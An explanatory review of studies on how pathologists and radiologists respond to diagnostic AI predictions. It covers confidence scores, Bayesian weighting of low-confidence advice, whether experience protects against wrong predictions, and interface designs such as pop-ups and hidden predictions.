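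The laryngeal model should seldom give scores like those for slide E, because its training penalises mistakes more heavily the further the predicted class is from the correct one. Lubrano and colleagues examined the slides where the top two classes had the closest scores, and those classes were always adjacent. With a standard training method that penalises all mistakes equally, the top two classes were sometimes not adjacent.

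If the model's top two classes are always neighbours and it predicts low-grade dysplasia, its second choice must be normal tissue or high-grade dysplasia, so carcinoma can rank no higher than third. The model labelled some of the six carcinomas it missed as low-grade dysplasia or non-dysplastic tissue. Their low scores probably meant that it rated two wrong diagnoses about equally likely. The warning was justified, but a pathologist who asked for the model's second choice would still not have seen carcinoma.

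A low score doesn't show the cause of the doubt either. A slanting cut and a truly borderline lesion might both score 7%, but the first calls for another section of the tissue and the second perhaps for a colleague's opinion. In a lung cancer screening example from Wang and colleagues, a model wrongly predicted cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916. Their method traced about half of this uncertainty to whether the man smoked. An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that one needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. Uncertainty is easier to split up for a list of facts about a patient than for a slide, where a tile may contribute for reasons that nobody can identify.

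### Where to divide high from low

The developers of the laryngeal model set the threshold at 0.5 because this brought its overall AUC on the validation slides above 0.9, presumably counting only slides that scored above the threshold. A pathologist can't work out from this AUC how many of the predictions labelled "high" are right.

A hospital would do better to start from the error rate it can accept. Lubrano and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing a threshold above which at least 95% of the slides called normal are free of dysplasia and cancer. Their median split reached only 87%. *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019) describes a system with three thresholds, which its developers chose so that the predictions above them would be 90%, 95% and 98% accurate at one laboratory. The thresholds were 0.33, 0.76 and 0.99, so the score had no simple relation to accuracy. The developers then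 kept the same thresholds for three other laboratories, which is convenient but risky if scores shift as they did in the skin study.

Any single threshold also gives very different predictions the same label. Suppose 80 predictions are labelled "high". Sixty score around 95%, and 57 of these are right. The other 20 score around 55%, and 13 are right. Overall, 70 of the 80 (88%) are right. A pathologist who knows only this figure will trust the lower-scoring predictions too much, since only 65% of them are right, and the higher-scoring ones slightly too little.

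Near the threshold, a small change in risk can change the confidence label. If the risk of high-grade dysplasia on slide A were 0.25 instead of 0.20, its score would fall from 0.51 to 0.49 and its label would change from high to low. A different scanner, or even a second scan of the same slide, could plausibly cause a change of that size.

The French readers also saw the percentage, but Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues compared only the high and low groups, so their results can't show whether readers treated a score of 49% differently from one of 2%.

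## How much weight a low-confidence prediction deserves, and how much it gets

A low confidence score is a reason to give a prediction less weight, but not always to ignore it. How much a pathologist should change her mind depends on how sure she already was, and on how often the model would make the same prediction if she were right compared with if she were wrong.

Suppose she thinks a laryngeal biopsy shows carcinoma and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The model predicts something milder. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives her new odds:

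new odds = old odds × Pr(milder prediction | carcinoma) ÷ Pr(milder prediction | no carcinoma)

The table uses invented figures for the two probabilities. When this model's score is high, it gives a milder prediction for 2% of carcinomas and 95% of other slides. When its score is low, the figures are 40% and 80%, respectively.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Milder prediction if carcinoma | 0.02 | 0.40 |
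| Milder prediction if not | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| New odds of carcinoma | 0.084 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| New probability of carcinoma | 8% | 67% |

After the high-scoring prediction, her diagnosis of carcinoma is probably wrong, but an 8% chance of cancer still justifies looking at another section. Carcinoma is still twice as likely as not after the low-scoring prediction, so she has reason to look again but should keep her diagnosis rather than report low-grade dysplasia.

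A less certain pathologist could reasonably reach a different conclusion. The low-scoring prediction halves the odds of carcinoma, which makes it less likely than not for anyone who started below 67%. The high-scoring prediction makes it less likely than not for anyone who started below about 98%. The pathologist's own calibration also matters. If she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 80% sure, she should start at 60%, and the low-scoring prediction should take her to 43%.

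The example also assumes that carcinomas get low scores as often as other slides. In Lubrano and colleagues' test of the laryngeal score, carcinoma had the highest average score, so a low score may be weak evidence against carcinoma. If carcinomas got low scores only half as often as other slides, her odds of carcinoma would halve again, leaving them at 1 to 1.

### When one bad cut misleads both

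A more serious assumption is that the model's errors are independent of hers. The 40% in the table is an average over all low-scoring carcinomas. On slides with a slanting cut, the model might give a milder prediction for 75% of carcinomas and 80% of cases without cancer. Her 80% confidence in carcinoma would then fall only to 79%, because the model makes nearly the same prediction whether or not there is cancer.

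A slide that can mislead both the pathologist and the model is most dangerous when they agree. Suppose a slanting cut has hidden the invasion from both, and she puts the probability of carcinoma at only 30%. If she applies the model's average figures, its prediction of a milder diagnosis lowers this to 18%, and she may feel safe to stop looking. The figures for slanting cuts would lower it only to 29%.

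In the lung trial, the unassisted pathologists tended to be wrong on the same cases as the model. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have been right in about 100 of the 120 reads where the model was wrong, instead of 34.

### Five experts and an uncertainty score

Few studies have looked at how doctors use a prediction they can see is uncertain, and one of the most direct tests is from outside histopathology. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine microscope images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score, and asked them to rate how much they agreed with the classification. Three of the classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty.

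The experts agreed with a wrong classification in 12 of 30 responses (40%), and Wang and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty score alone is not enough to prevent over-reliance. But in half of the 30 responses, the uncertainty score was low, which encouraged the experts to agree. The researchers don't report how many of the 12 agreements came with high uncertainty, so the experts could have ignored anywhere from 0 to 12 of the 15 high-uncertainty warnings.

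The experts also didn't classify the cells themselves before seeing the model's answer, so they might have got some of the 12 wrong anyway. The survey was much harder than ordinary use, because six of its nine predictions were wrong. In the paper's tests on blood cells, only about 0.3% of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty were wrong, but wrong predictions with low uncertainty made up a third of the survey.

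After each rating, the experts saw an explanation of the uncertainty, in the form of highlights on the image. The method compares each part of the image with a reconstruction of it and gives more weight to the parts that influenced the prediction:

uncertainty = sum over all parts of (reconstruction error × importance to the prediction)

Because the score is a sum, the software can show how much each part contributed. In one example from the paper, it highlighted a cell's indented nucleus, a shape typical of an immature white blood cell but unusual for a mature one. This gives an expert a specific feature to check, which a score alone would not.

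The experts then reported whether the explanation had changed their confidence in the prediction. Overall, it raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect on wrong predictions with low uncertainty was mixed. Confidence rose in four of those responses, and each time the expert explained that the highlights matched what she herself had been unsure about. An explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing by showing that the model and the expert have trouble with the same feature. The researchers didn't ask the experts to rate their agreement again, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have reduced the 12 agreements.

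### Low scores in the lung trial

The lung trial has far more reads, and they are of tissue. But the pathologists saw only the model's predicted label, not its confidence score. Afterwards, Guo and colleagues sorted the 658 cases into three groups by the model's highest class probability, using separate cut-offs for each of the four diagnostic questions.

| | Lowest scores | Middle | Highest scores |
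|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 242 | 209 | 207 |
| Average highest probability | 0.890 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Model right | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Pathologists right, unassisted | 77.0% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Pathologists right, assisted | 87.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% |

The model helped most where its scores were lowest. All 15 of its wrong predictions were also among the low-scoring cases, so a warning on every such case would have flagged all the errors, along with 227 correct predictions, or about 15 for each wrong one.

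The published percentages also let us calculate how much weight these low-scoring predictions deserved. In the lowest-scoring group, the model was right and the unassisted pathologist wrong in 360 reads, and the reverse was true in 34. When only one of them was right, it was the model more than ten times as often as the pathologist, so a pathologist who knew nothing else about the case should have accepted the model's diagnosis.

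The pathologists gave the predictions less weight than that. With the model's help, their wrong diagnoses in the lowest group fell from 446 to 251, but if they had copied every prediction, there would have been 120. They closed about 60% of the gap between their accuracy and the model's in the lowest group, 53% in the middle group and 62% in the highest. The similarity of these shares isn't surprising, since nothing on the screen distinguished low-scoring predictions from high-scoring ones.

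This doesn't mean that pathologists elsewhere should copy a low-scoring prediction from this model, which might do much worse on another hospital's slides.

The pathologists also became more confident in their own diagnoses with the model, from an average of 8.3 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale. For the frozen sections, their confidence rose from 8.0 to 8.9, although 12% of their assisted diagnoses of these sections were still wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that accuracy and confidence rose together. The average is reassuring, but a label without a score gave the pathologists no reason to stay more doubtful about the cases where the model's confidence was lowest.

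### When low-confidence advice helps

The laryngeal readers could see the confidence score, and on low-scoring slides the model's help made no measurable difference to their agreement with the reference diagnosis. The model's own kappa on these slides was only about half of theirs, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the "low" label put them off useful advice.

"Low" confidence also meant different things in the two studies. In the lung trial's lowest-confidence group, the highest probability averaged 0.89. With only two possible diagnoses, the other averaged 0.11. The laryngeal software would have labelled a gap of 0.78 between them as high confidence.

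To see when following low-confidence advice pays, consider a reader who switches to the model's answer whenever they disagree. She gains a correct diagnosis where only the model is right and loses one where only she is right. On any group of slides, the difference between these is also the difference in accuracy:

model's accuracy − reader's accuracy = share where only the model is right − share where only the reader is right

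In the lung trial's lowest group, this was 18.6% − 1.8%, or nearly 17 percentage points in the model's favour. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues didn't publish these shares for low-scoring slides, but the kappas strongly suggest that always switching would have made their readers' diagnoses worse.

A pathologist who doesn't always switch to the model's diagnosis can benefit from a model less accurate than she is if she can tell from the slide which of them is right, but this is harder when the model's confidence is low. As a working rule, low-confidence advice is worth following only where the model is still more accurate than the pathologist on those cases. Otherwise, its disagreement is at most a reason to look at the slide again.

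A hospital can't apply this rule using the model's accuracy alone, because unassisted pathologists may do no better on the same cases. Suppose that all 15 of the lung model's errors were among the 36 cases with the lowest scores. The model would be right on only 58% of those cases. Unassisted pathologists were right in 28% of reads on the 15 cases that the model got wrong and in 80% of reads on the rest of the lowest group. If the other 21 cases were typical of that group, the pathologists would have been right about 59% of the time, about the same as the model.

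Average accuracy is also too coarse for a pathologist who has found a cancer and needs to know how often someone in her position is right. In the laryngeal study, all six carcinomas that the model missed had low scores. The pathologist was therefore wrong whenever a high-scoring prediction contradicted an unassisted diagnosis of carcinoma. When a low-scoring prediction contradicted one, the pathologist was right in up to 34 reads. The readers made about 36 false carcinoma diagnoses without the model, but some of these were probably on high-scoring slides or on slides that the model also called carcinoma. The pathologist's chance of being right against a low-scoring prediction was therefore roughly even, and perhaps better.

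This estimate is rough because it rests on only six carcinomas, but it suggests that the readers who switched to low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue were unwise. When cancer is as likely as not, a pathologist should ask for another section or a colleague's opinion before reporting something harmless.

### Would readers do better with a visible score?

Comparing the two studies can't show what difference a visible score makes, because they also covered different organs and used models of very different quality. A brief literature search found no pathology experiment that showed readers the same predictions with and without the score. Guo and colleagues recommend that future studies test whether a calibrated confidence score would help pathologists decide when to accept a prediction.

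*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an online experiment from outside pathology, is a possible template. It compared four displays: no confidence information, the model's raw probability, a calibrated probability, and the calibrated probability expressed as a frequency. For a pathologist, the last might read "of 100 predictions like this one, about 60 are right". The researchers also took account of each participant's first answer and their confidence in it, and examined who was willing to switch when the AI disagreed, including whether age, gender or familiarity with statistics mattered.

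This design would suit the laryngeal score particularly well. If readers followed fewer wrong predictions when shown a frequency instead of the margin, misunderstanding of the margin would be part of the problem. If the display made no difference, readers may have understood the warning and found the prediction convincing anyway.

Some developers have made the software respond to low confidence. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2020) describes Impetus, a tool that sorts slides into high, middle and low confidence and does less unprompted as confidence falls. One rule puts a slide in the low group if the model's predictions are uncertain for more than 300 of the small patches that make up the image.

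Hiding low-confidence predictions is sensible if they are as poor as the laryngeal model's, but it can lead to fewer correct diagnoses if they are not. In the lung trial, the model's help produced a net gain of 445 correct diagnoses, 195 of them in the group with the lowest confidence scores. Hiding the predictions for that group would probably have removed about 44% of the benefit.

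## Whether experience protects against a wrong prediction

Experienced readers are often less likely than inexperienced ones to follow a model's mistakes, but there is little evidence from pathology, and researchers use "experience" to mean different things. It can mean decades of practice, specialisation in the organ on the slide, confidence in one's own judgment, or familiarity with AI, and a pathologist can have any of these without the others. In the laryngeal study, the readers who followed wrong predictions included a newly qualified pathologist and a head-and-neck specialist.

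### Years in practice

The main evidence on years in practice comes from the tumour-cell experiment. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their 28 participants into four bands of experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15) and asked them to rate their confidence in every estimate. They then fitted a regression to their normalised reliance measure:

reliance ≈ 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × confidence alone + 0.08 × confidence with the model

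Experience is scored from 0 for the lowest band to 3 for the highest, and confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"). The starting value of 0.51 therefore applies to a pathologist with under five years' experience and no confidence in either estimate, a profile few real pathologists would fit. At the participants' average confidence ratings, the formula gives a reliance of about 0.65 for the least experienced band and 0.47 for the most experienced.

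The 95% confidence interval for the effect of experience is −0.09 to −0.02 per band, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But only two participants had under five years' experience and only three had 10 to 15, so the result mostly reflects a comparison between eight people with 5 to 10 years and fifteen with more than 15. It provides very little evidence about trainees.

It is also unclear whether the model influenced the experienced participants less. Because the normalised measure also counts random changes in estimates, pathologists who give more consistent estimates will appear to rely less on the model even if it influences them just as much.

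Even a real drop in reliance with experience would not show protection against wrong predictions, because the measure counts a move towards an accurate estimate the same as a move towards a poor one. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may make too little use of good advice. A more informative test would be whether more experienced participants give the model less weight specifically when its estimate is worse than their own. The public data would allow this test, but the result would be rough because two of the experience bands contain so few people.

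### Feeling sure before and after

Participants who were more confident in their unassisted estimate relied on the model slightly less, by 0.03 per step of confidence. The confidence interval reaches zero, so this effect is less certain than the one for experience. They rated their confidence at least two weeks before they saw the model's estimate, so the model can't have influenced the ratings. But the image could explain the link, because a pathologist looking at a clear image is likely to feel sure and to give a similar number both times.

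Reliance on the model was 0.08 higher for each step up in confidence in the assisted estimate. Over the full confidence scale, the difference is 0.32, compared with 0.18 between the lowest and highest experience bands. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the model align their estimates with it more. The reverse is just as plausible, because participants rated their confidence when they submitted their answer, and someone who had settled on a number close to the model's might feel surer because the two agreed.

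Either way, a hospital can't treat a pathologist's confidence in her assisted diagnosis as a sign that she has judged the case independently.

### Right and wrong predictions on liver cancer slides

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when the model is wrong. Eleven pathologists at Stanford classified 80 liver tumours as either hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction affects treatment because surgeons widely offer a liver transplant for hepatocellular carcinoma but often can't for cholangiocarcinoma.

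Each pathologist read every slide with and without the model, at least two weeks apart. In the assisted reads, they chose one or more areas of tumour, uploaded them, and saw a probability for each diagnosis, along with a heatmap. The model was right 84% of the time.

A wrong prediction cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without the model (odds ratio 0.253, 95% confidence interval 0.126 to 0.507), while a correct one multiplied them by 4.3. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a pathologist who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. A wrong prediction would lower her odds to about 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of being right, and a correct one would raise them to about 17 to 1, or 94%.

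Kiani and colleagues report that both effects held at every level of experience. Experience can still offer some protection if it makes a reader more accurate, because the same odds ratio then lowers her accuracy by less. If a specialist is right 95% of the time, her odds of being right are 19 to 1. A wrong prediction reduces them to 4.8 to 1, which is an accuracy of 83%. She would lose 12 correct diagnoses in every 100, while the pathologist who started at 80% would lose 30.

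The evidence that the odds ratio is the same for everyone is also weak. Kiani and colleagues give no separate figures for each group. Their regression allows experience to affect accuracy, but not to change the effect of a wrong prediction, so it produces one odds ratio for all 11 readers. It used 278 reads, half of them presumably unassisted, which leaves about 139 wrong predictions across four groups. They have put the results online, so someone could check how much the groups differed.

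Readers chose their own image areas, which also complicates the comparison. Specialists may have picked more typical areas of tumour and got better predictions, so the groups may not have faced the same mistakes.

### Why years are a poor measure of expertise

The accuracy of the four groups shows why it matters what kind of experience a study measures.

| Readers | Years of independent practice | Right unassisted | Right assisted |
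|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gastrointestinal specialists | 8, 8 and 35 | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 specialists in other organs | 16, 25 and 29 | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| 3 residents | None | 85.8% | 89.6% |
| 2 recently trained pathologists | 1 and 1 | 96.9% | 93.1% |

The specialists in other organs had practised for at least 16 years, but they had not diagnosed these cancers for five years or more, and they did no better than the residents. The two most accurate readers had only a year of independent practice, but they had seen such cases during a recent fellowship in general surgical pathology. If Kiani and colleagues had recorded only years in practice, their results would have suggested that experience hardly matters. Rosbach and colleagues recorded only years, so their coefficient could miss large differences between people who estimate tumour cell percentage every week and people who rarely do.

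The two recently trained pathologists were also the only group that did worse with the model, with 149 correct diagnoses out of 160 instead of 155. A difference of six diagnoses across two people could easily be chance, but a decline would make sense, because someone who is right 97% of the time has little to gain from a model that is right 84% of the time. The study's headline result depends on whether these two are included. With all 11 pathologists, the model made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.184). The improvement became significant (p = 0.045) when Kiani and colleagues left out these two, who did not fit their main experience groups.

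Pathologists appear more vulnerable to a wrong prediction when the slide is difficult. When the model was wrong, assisted pathologists were right 31% of the time on poorly differentiated tumours, which have lost most of the features of their original tissue, and 65% of the time on other tumours. Their unassisted accuracy was 76% and 92%, respectively, but those figures cover all slides of each kind, and the slides that misled the model may have been harder than the rest. If pathologists rely on the model when they find a slide hard, knowledge of the organ would protect specialists mainly by making fewer slides hard for them.

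### Senior and junior readers in the lung trial

The lung trial had four senior and four junior pathologists, all board-certified. Guo and colleagues counted anyone with more than five years of subspecialty experience as senior. With the model, the juniors' accuracy rose from about 76% to 88%, and the seniors' from 91% to 95%. The juniors gained more because they started further below the model's own accuracy of 97.7%. They closed 57% of that gap, while the seniors closed 64% of theirs.

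All eight readers would have been more accurate if they had copied every prediction, so neither group relied on the model too much on average. This doesn't show how well either group resisted the model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues break down responses to wrong predictions by diagnostic question but not by seniority.

Even a breakdown of the 12 overturned diagnoses by seniority could mislead, because seniors have more correct diagnoses to abandon. In 34 of the reads with a wrong AI prediction, the pathologists had been right when working without the AI. If seniors had made 24 of these correct diagnoses and juniors 10, and each group had abandoned six, the seniors would have given up 25% of theirs and the juniors 60%.

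### Three comparisons from radiology

Radiologists have tested the effect of experience more directly, though on very different tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions made up by the researchers, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

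Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience clearly helped in this experiment, and the very experienced readers' higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the difference. Wrong suggestions reduced the inexperienced readers' odds of being right to about a sixteenth of their odds with correct suggestions, and the very experienced readers' odds to a little under a fifth. But very experienced readers still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The comparison is with correct suggestions, not unassisted reading, so some of the fall may reflect help from the correct suggestions.

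The experts did much better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, with and without software that marked suspicious places. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The researchers compared how readers rated the same stretches of artery with and without the false marks.

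| Readers (3 in each group) | Rated "certainly not present" alone | With a false mark | Follow-up MRI advised alone | With a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

The residents were also the only group that clearly benefited. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. Across three residents and 12 aneurysms, that is about 11 more detections, but also 12 more unnecessary recommendations for an MRI. Most patients would probably accept that trade-off, though it would be less favourable in routine practice, where aneurysms are much rarer than in this sample.

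Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Expertise may therefore stop a wrong mark from changing a doctor's opinion but still not spare the patient unnecessary follow-up. A pathologist who is sure the model is wrong could face the same pressure when she writes her report.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper contrast between junior and senior trainees. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident saw each case once, with either a reasonable or a misleading estimate. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45% with a misleading one. For residents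 in years four and five, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, the figures were 91% with a reasonable estimate and 89% with a misleading one.

Senior residents were almost immune to the misleading estimates, while very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not. The format of the cases may explain the difference. The residents read written descriptions without images, so they didn't have to find anything on a scan. If a description lists the typical signs of cancer and the AI gives a low risk, anyone who knows those signs can see the conflict. The misleading estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the reasonable ones. A pathologist looking at a badly cut biopsy has no written description and must decide what the cells show.

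The senior residents' trust in the AI also depended more on whether it was right. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in its estimates was 5 when the estimates were reasonable and 1 when they were misleading, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior residents. The juniors partly noticed when estimates were misleading but often followed them anyway. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues didn't test the residents without the AI, so it isn't clear how many of these cases the juniors would have got right alone.

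### Familiarity with AI

A pathologist who has used AI for years might be better at spotting its mistakes, or might have stopped looking for them. Neither the liver study nor the tumour-cell experiment analysed its readers' previous use of such tools.

Sánchez describes a trial from general medicine in which all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that also holds for pathologists, general knowledge of AI may matter less than the ability to judge advice of any kind.

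Knowing how a particular model fails would probably be more useful. A pathologist who has seen it miss carcinomas on slanting cuts has a reason to doubt it on the next one. Brief exposure to a model when it is performing well could have the opposite effect. The mammography and aneurysm researchers both showed their readers only correct AI output at the start, which may have made the later errors more persuasive.

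### When a junior reader should defer more

The less accurate a reader is, the more often the model will be right when they disagree. If a is the reader's accuracy, m is the model's, and their errors are independent, then among the cases where only one of them is right, the model's share is

m(1 − a) ÷ [m(1 − a) + a(1 − m)]

With the accuracies from the liver study, this gives 23% for the gastrointestinal specialists, 47% for the residents, 50% for the specialists in other organs and 15% for the two recently trained pathologists. The gastrointestinal specialists should usually have kept their own diagnosis, while the residents had little reason to prefer theirs. With the much more accurate lung model, the share would be 81% even for the seniors, and 93% for the juniors. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent.

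A junior reader can therefore abandon more correct diagnoses than a senior one and still be using the model sensibly. The next table shows how many diagnoses two hypothetical readers would get right in 100 disagreements with the model if they followed it cautiously or readily. In each disagreement, either the reader or the model is correct. The model is correct in 70 of the junior's disagreements and 30 of the senior's.

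| How the reader responds | Junior: correct diagnoses | Senior: correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Readily: follows 80% of right and 50% of wrong predictions | 71 | 59 |
| Cautiously: follows 50% of right and 20% of wrong predictions | 59 | 71 |

The junior makes the most correct diagnoses when she follows the model readily, even though she then abandons half of the correct diagnoses it contradicts. If she were as cautious as the senior, she would keep more of those but miss more of the model's corrections, leaving her with 12 fewer correct diagnoses overall. A study that reported only the correct diagnoses she abandoned would make her look careless.

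### How to test for excess deference

A pathologist defers too much to the model if she would diagnose more accurately by following it less. To test whether juniors do this more than seniors, researchers need to measure how often each group follows the model when only the model is right and when only the pathologist is right. If juniors follow it more in both cases, they may have less reason to trust their own diagnoses. If they follow more of the wrong predictions but no more of the right ones, they are worse than seniors at telling the two apart.

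If most juniors misread a slide alone, few of them have a correct diagnosis to abandon, and those few may have guessed. A fairer test would use slides that both juniors and veterans usually get right, and would show each reader either a right or a wrong prediction at random, as in the breast-imaging study. A second unassisted read would again be a useful control. To separate years of experience from specialist knowledge, the researchers would also have to recruit veterans from outside the specialty and recently qualified specialists.

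Researchers could then vary the model's accuracy. If pathologists are told that one model is right 95% of the time and another 70%, and see this for themselves on practice slides, a sensible pathologist will follow the second less often. A pathologist who follows both equally often is not taking their reliability into account, however senior she is.

Researchers could also ask pathologists for probabilities before and after they see the prediction. In the earlier example of a low-scoring prediction, a pathologist who was 80% sure of carcinoma should have dropped to 67%, because the prediction halved the odds. If she drops to 33% instead, her odds have fallen from 4:1 to 1:2, an eighth of what they were, and she has treated weak evidence as if it were much stronger. This test works equally well for residents and professors, because it compares how far they changed their minds with how far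 the prediction should have changed them, however sure they were at first.

These tests should also weight each mistake by how much it could harm the patient. A junior pathologist can usually defer more safely to a prediction of carcinoma, at least until a colleague has looked at the slide, than to a prediction that the tissue is benign.

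## Changing what the screen shows

Training a specialist takes years, but a laboratory can change what its software displays much sooner. The right change depends on why the pathologist accepts a wrong prediction. If she overlooks a low confidence score, a more noticeable warning might help. If she sees the score but can't think of a better diagnosis, she needs different information.

Suppose a biopsy cut at a slant contains a laryngeal carcinoma. The model gives non-dysplastic tissue a probability of 0.10, low-grade dysplasia 0.40, high-grade dysplasia 0.33 and carcinoma 0.17. The table shows how different screens might display the model's output for this invented slide.

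| Display | What the pathologist sees | What it should help her do |
|---|---|---|
| French study | "Low-grade dysplasia, 7%, low", with an optional heatmap | |
| Pop-up | The same, with a warning that she has to close | Notice the low score |
| Hidden class | "Uncertain", perhaps with a region to inspect | Judge the slide without a wrong label to adopt |
| Two leading classes | "Low-grade or high-grade dysplasia" | Consider an alternative |
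| Prediction set (cut-off 0.15) | "Low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or carcinoma" | Keep carcinoma in mind |
| Local reliability | "Right on 14 of 20 similar slides" | Decide how much weight to give the prediction |
| Explanation | The areas or past cases that support the prediction | Check the grounds for it |

### A pop-up for low-confidence predictions

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues proposed a pop-up alert, which would make a low confidence score hard to miss, but they did not test it. A stricter version would require the pathologist to confirm reading the warning before entering a diagnosis.

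Giving pathologists time to look again may matter more than warning them, and a pop-up that closes with one click doesn't give them that time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment outside pathology that allocated people's time according to the model's confidence. When the model was unsure and wrong, this reduced people's biases and improved the joint result of person and model.

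The main drawback is alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings unread after seeing too many. In the lung trial, if a pop-up had appeared for every case in the lowest-scoring group, the eight pathologists would have closed 1,936 pop-ups. They overturned 12 correct diagnoses in the whole trial, so there would have been about 160 pop-ups for each overturned diagnosis. The model was also right on 94% of the cases in this group, and a pathologist who noticed this would have good reason to start dismissing the warnings. A lower threshold would produce fewer pop-ups but might miss some of the errors.

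Some false alarms are useful. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a review, cites a study in which pathologists valued a model's false-positive alerts because the highlighted areas needed a closer look and an immunostain. A low-confidence pop-up on a laryngeal biopsy, by contrast, doesn't show the pathologist where to look or how to settle the question, unless it also suggests a practical step, such as cutting another section.

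Pop-up warnings could make pathologists more likely to miss errors on slides that don't trigger one. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, participants overlooked dangerous prescriptions partly because no alert had appeared. A pathologist who gets used to warnings may also assume that a slide without one is safe, even though a model can be wrong when its confidence score is high.

### Hiding the predicted class

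If the software hides a wrong prediction, the pathologist can't adopt it. Researchers often assume that she will then decide as she would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The study did not involve tissue slides.

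Each clinician read nine case descriptions, each with a chest X-ray, and decided whether to treat the patient for each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Everyone did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all the model's predictions or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the software had flagged a prediction as potentially harmful.

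| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still left out necessary treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the hidden ones.

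The 5-point advantage of hiding predictions over showing them could be due to chance. The confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers compared each AI condition with the unassisted cases but did not compare the two directly. In an exploratory comparison, physicians recovered only 2 of the 10 points they had lost to wrong predictions, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered 13 of 18.

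The first explanation would apply to a laryngeal slide, but the second wouldn't, because the model predicts only one class and hiding it leaves no competing prediction. If "uncertain" makes a pathologist think the model found nothing definite, she may become less willing to diagnose carcinoma, which is the error the change is meant to prevent. A message such as "uncertain: carcinoma not excluded" might avoid this, but it would need its own test.

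Jabbour and colleagues also let the software use the known diagnoses, which no hospital has in advance, to find and hide every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right, compared with 94% of the lung trial's lowest-scoring predictions.

A better rule would hide a prediction only if showing it makes people's decisions worse. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, express the benefit of showing information as

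VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

VoI stands for value of information. For cases like x, r₀ is the average harm from people's errors when they don't see the information, and r₁ is the average harm when they do. The software should show the information only when r₀ − r₁ is positive. Harm can mean the share of wrong answers, but a hospital could count a missed carcinoma as ten times worse than confusing normal tissue with low-grade dysplasia.

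For the lung trial's lowest-scoring group, this value was about 10 percentage points, so hiding the predictions would have been a mistake. For the laryngeal model's low-scoring predictions, it was probably close to zero on average, because the readers' agreement with the reference diagnosis barely changed. It could still be negative if the hospital gives enough weight to the lost carcinomas.

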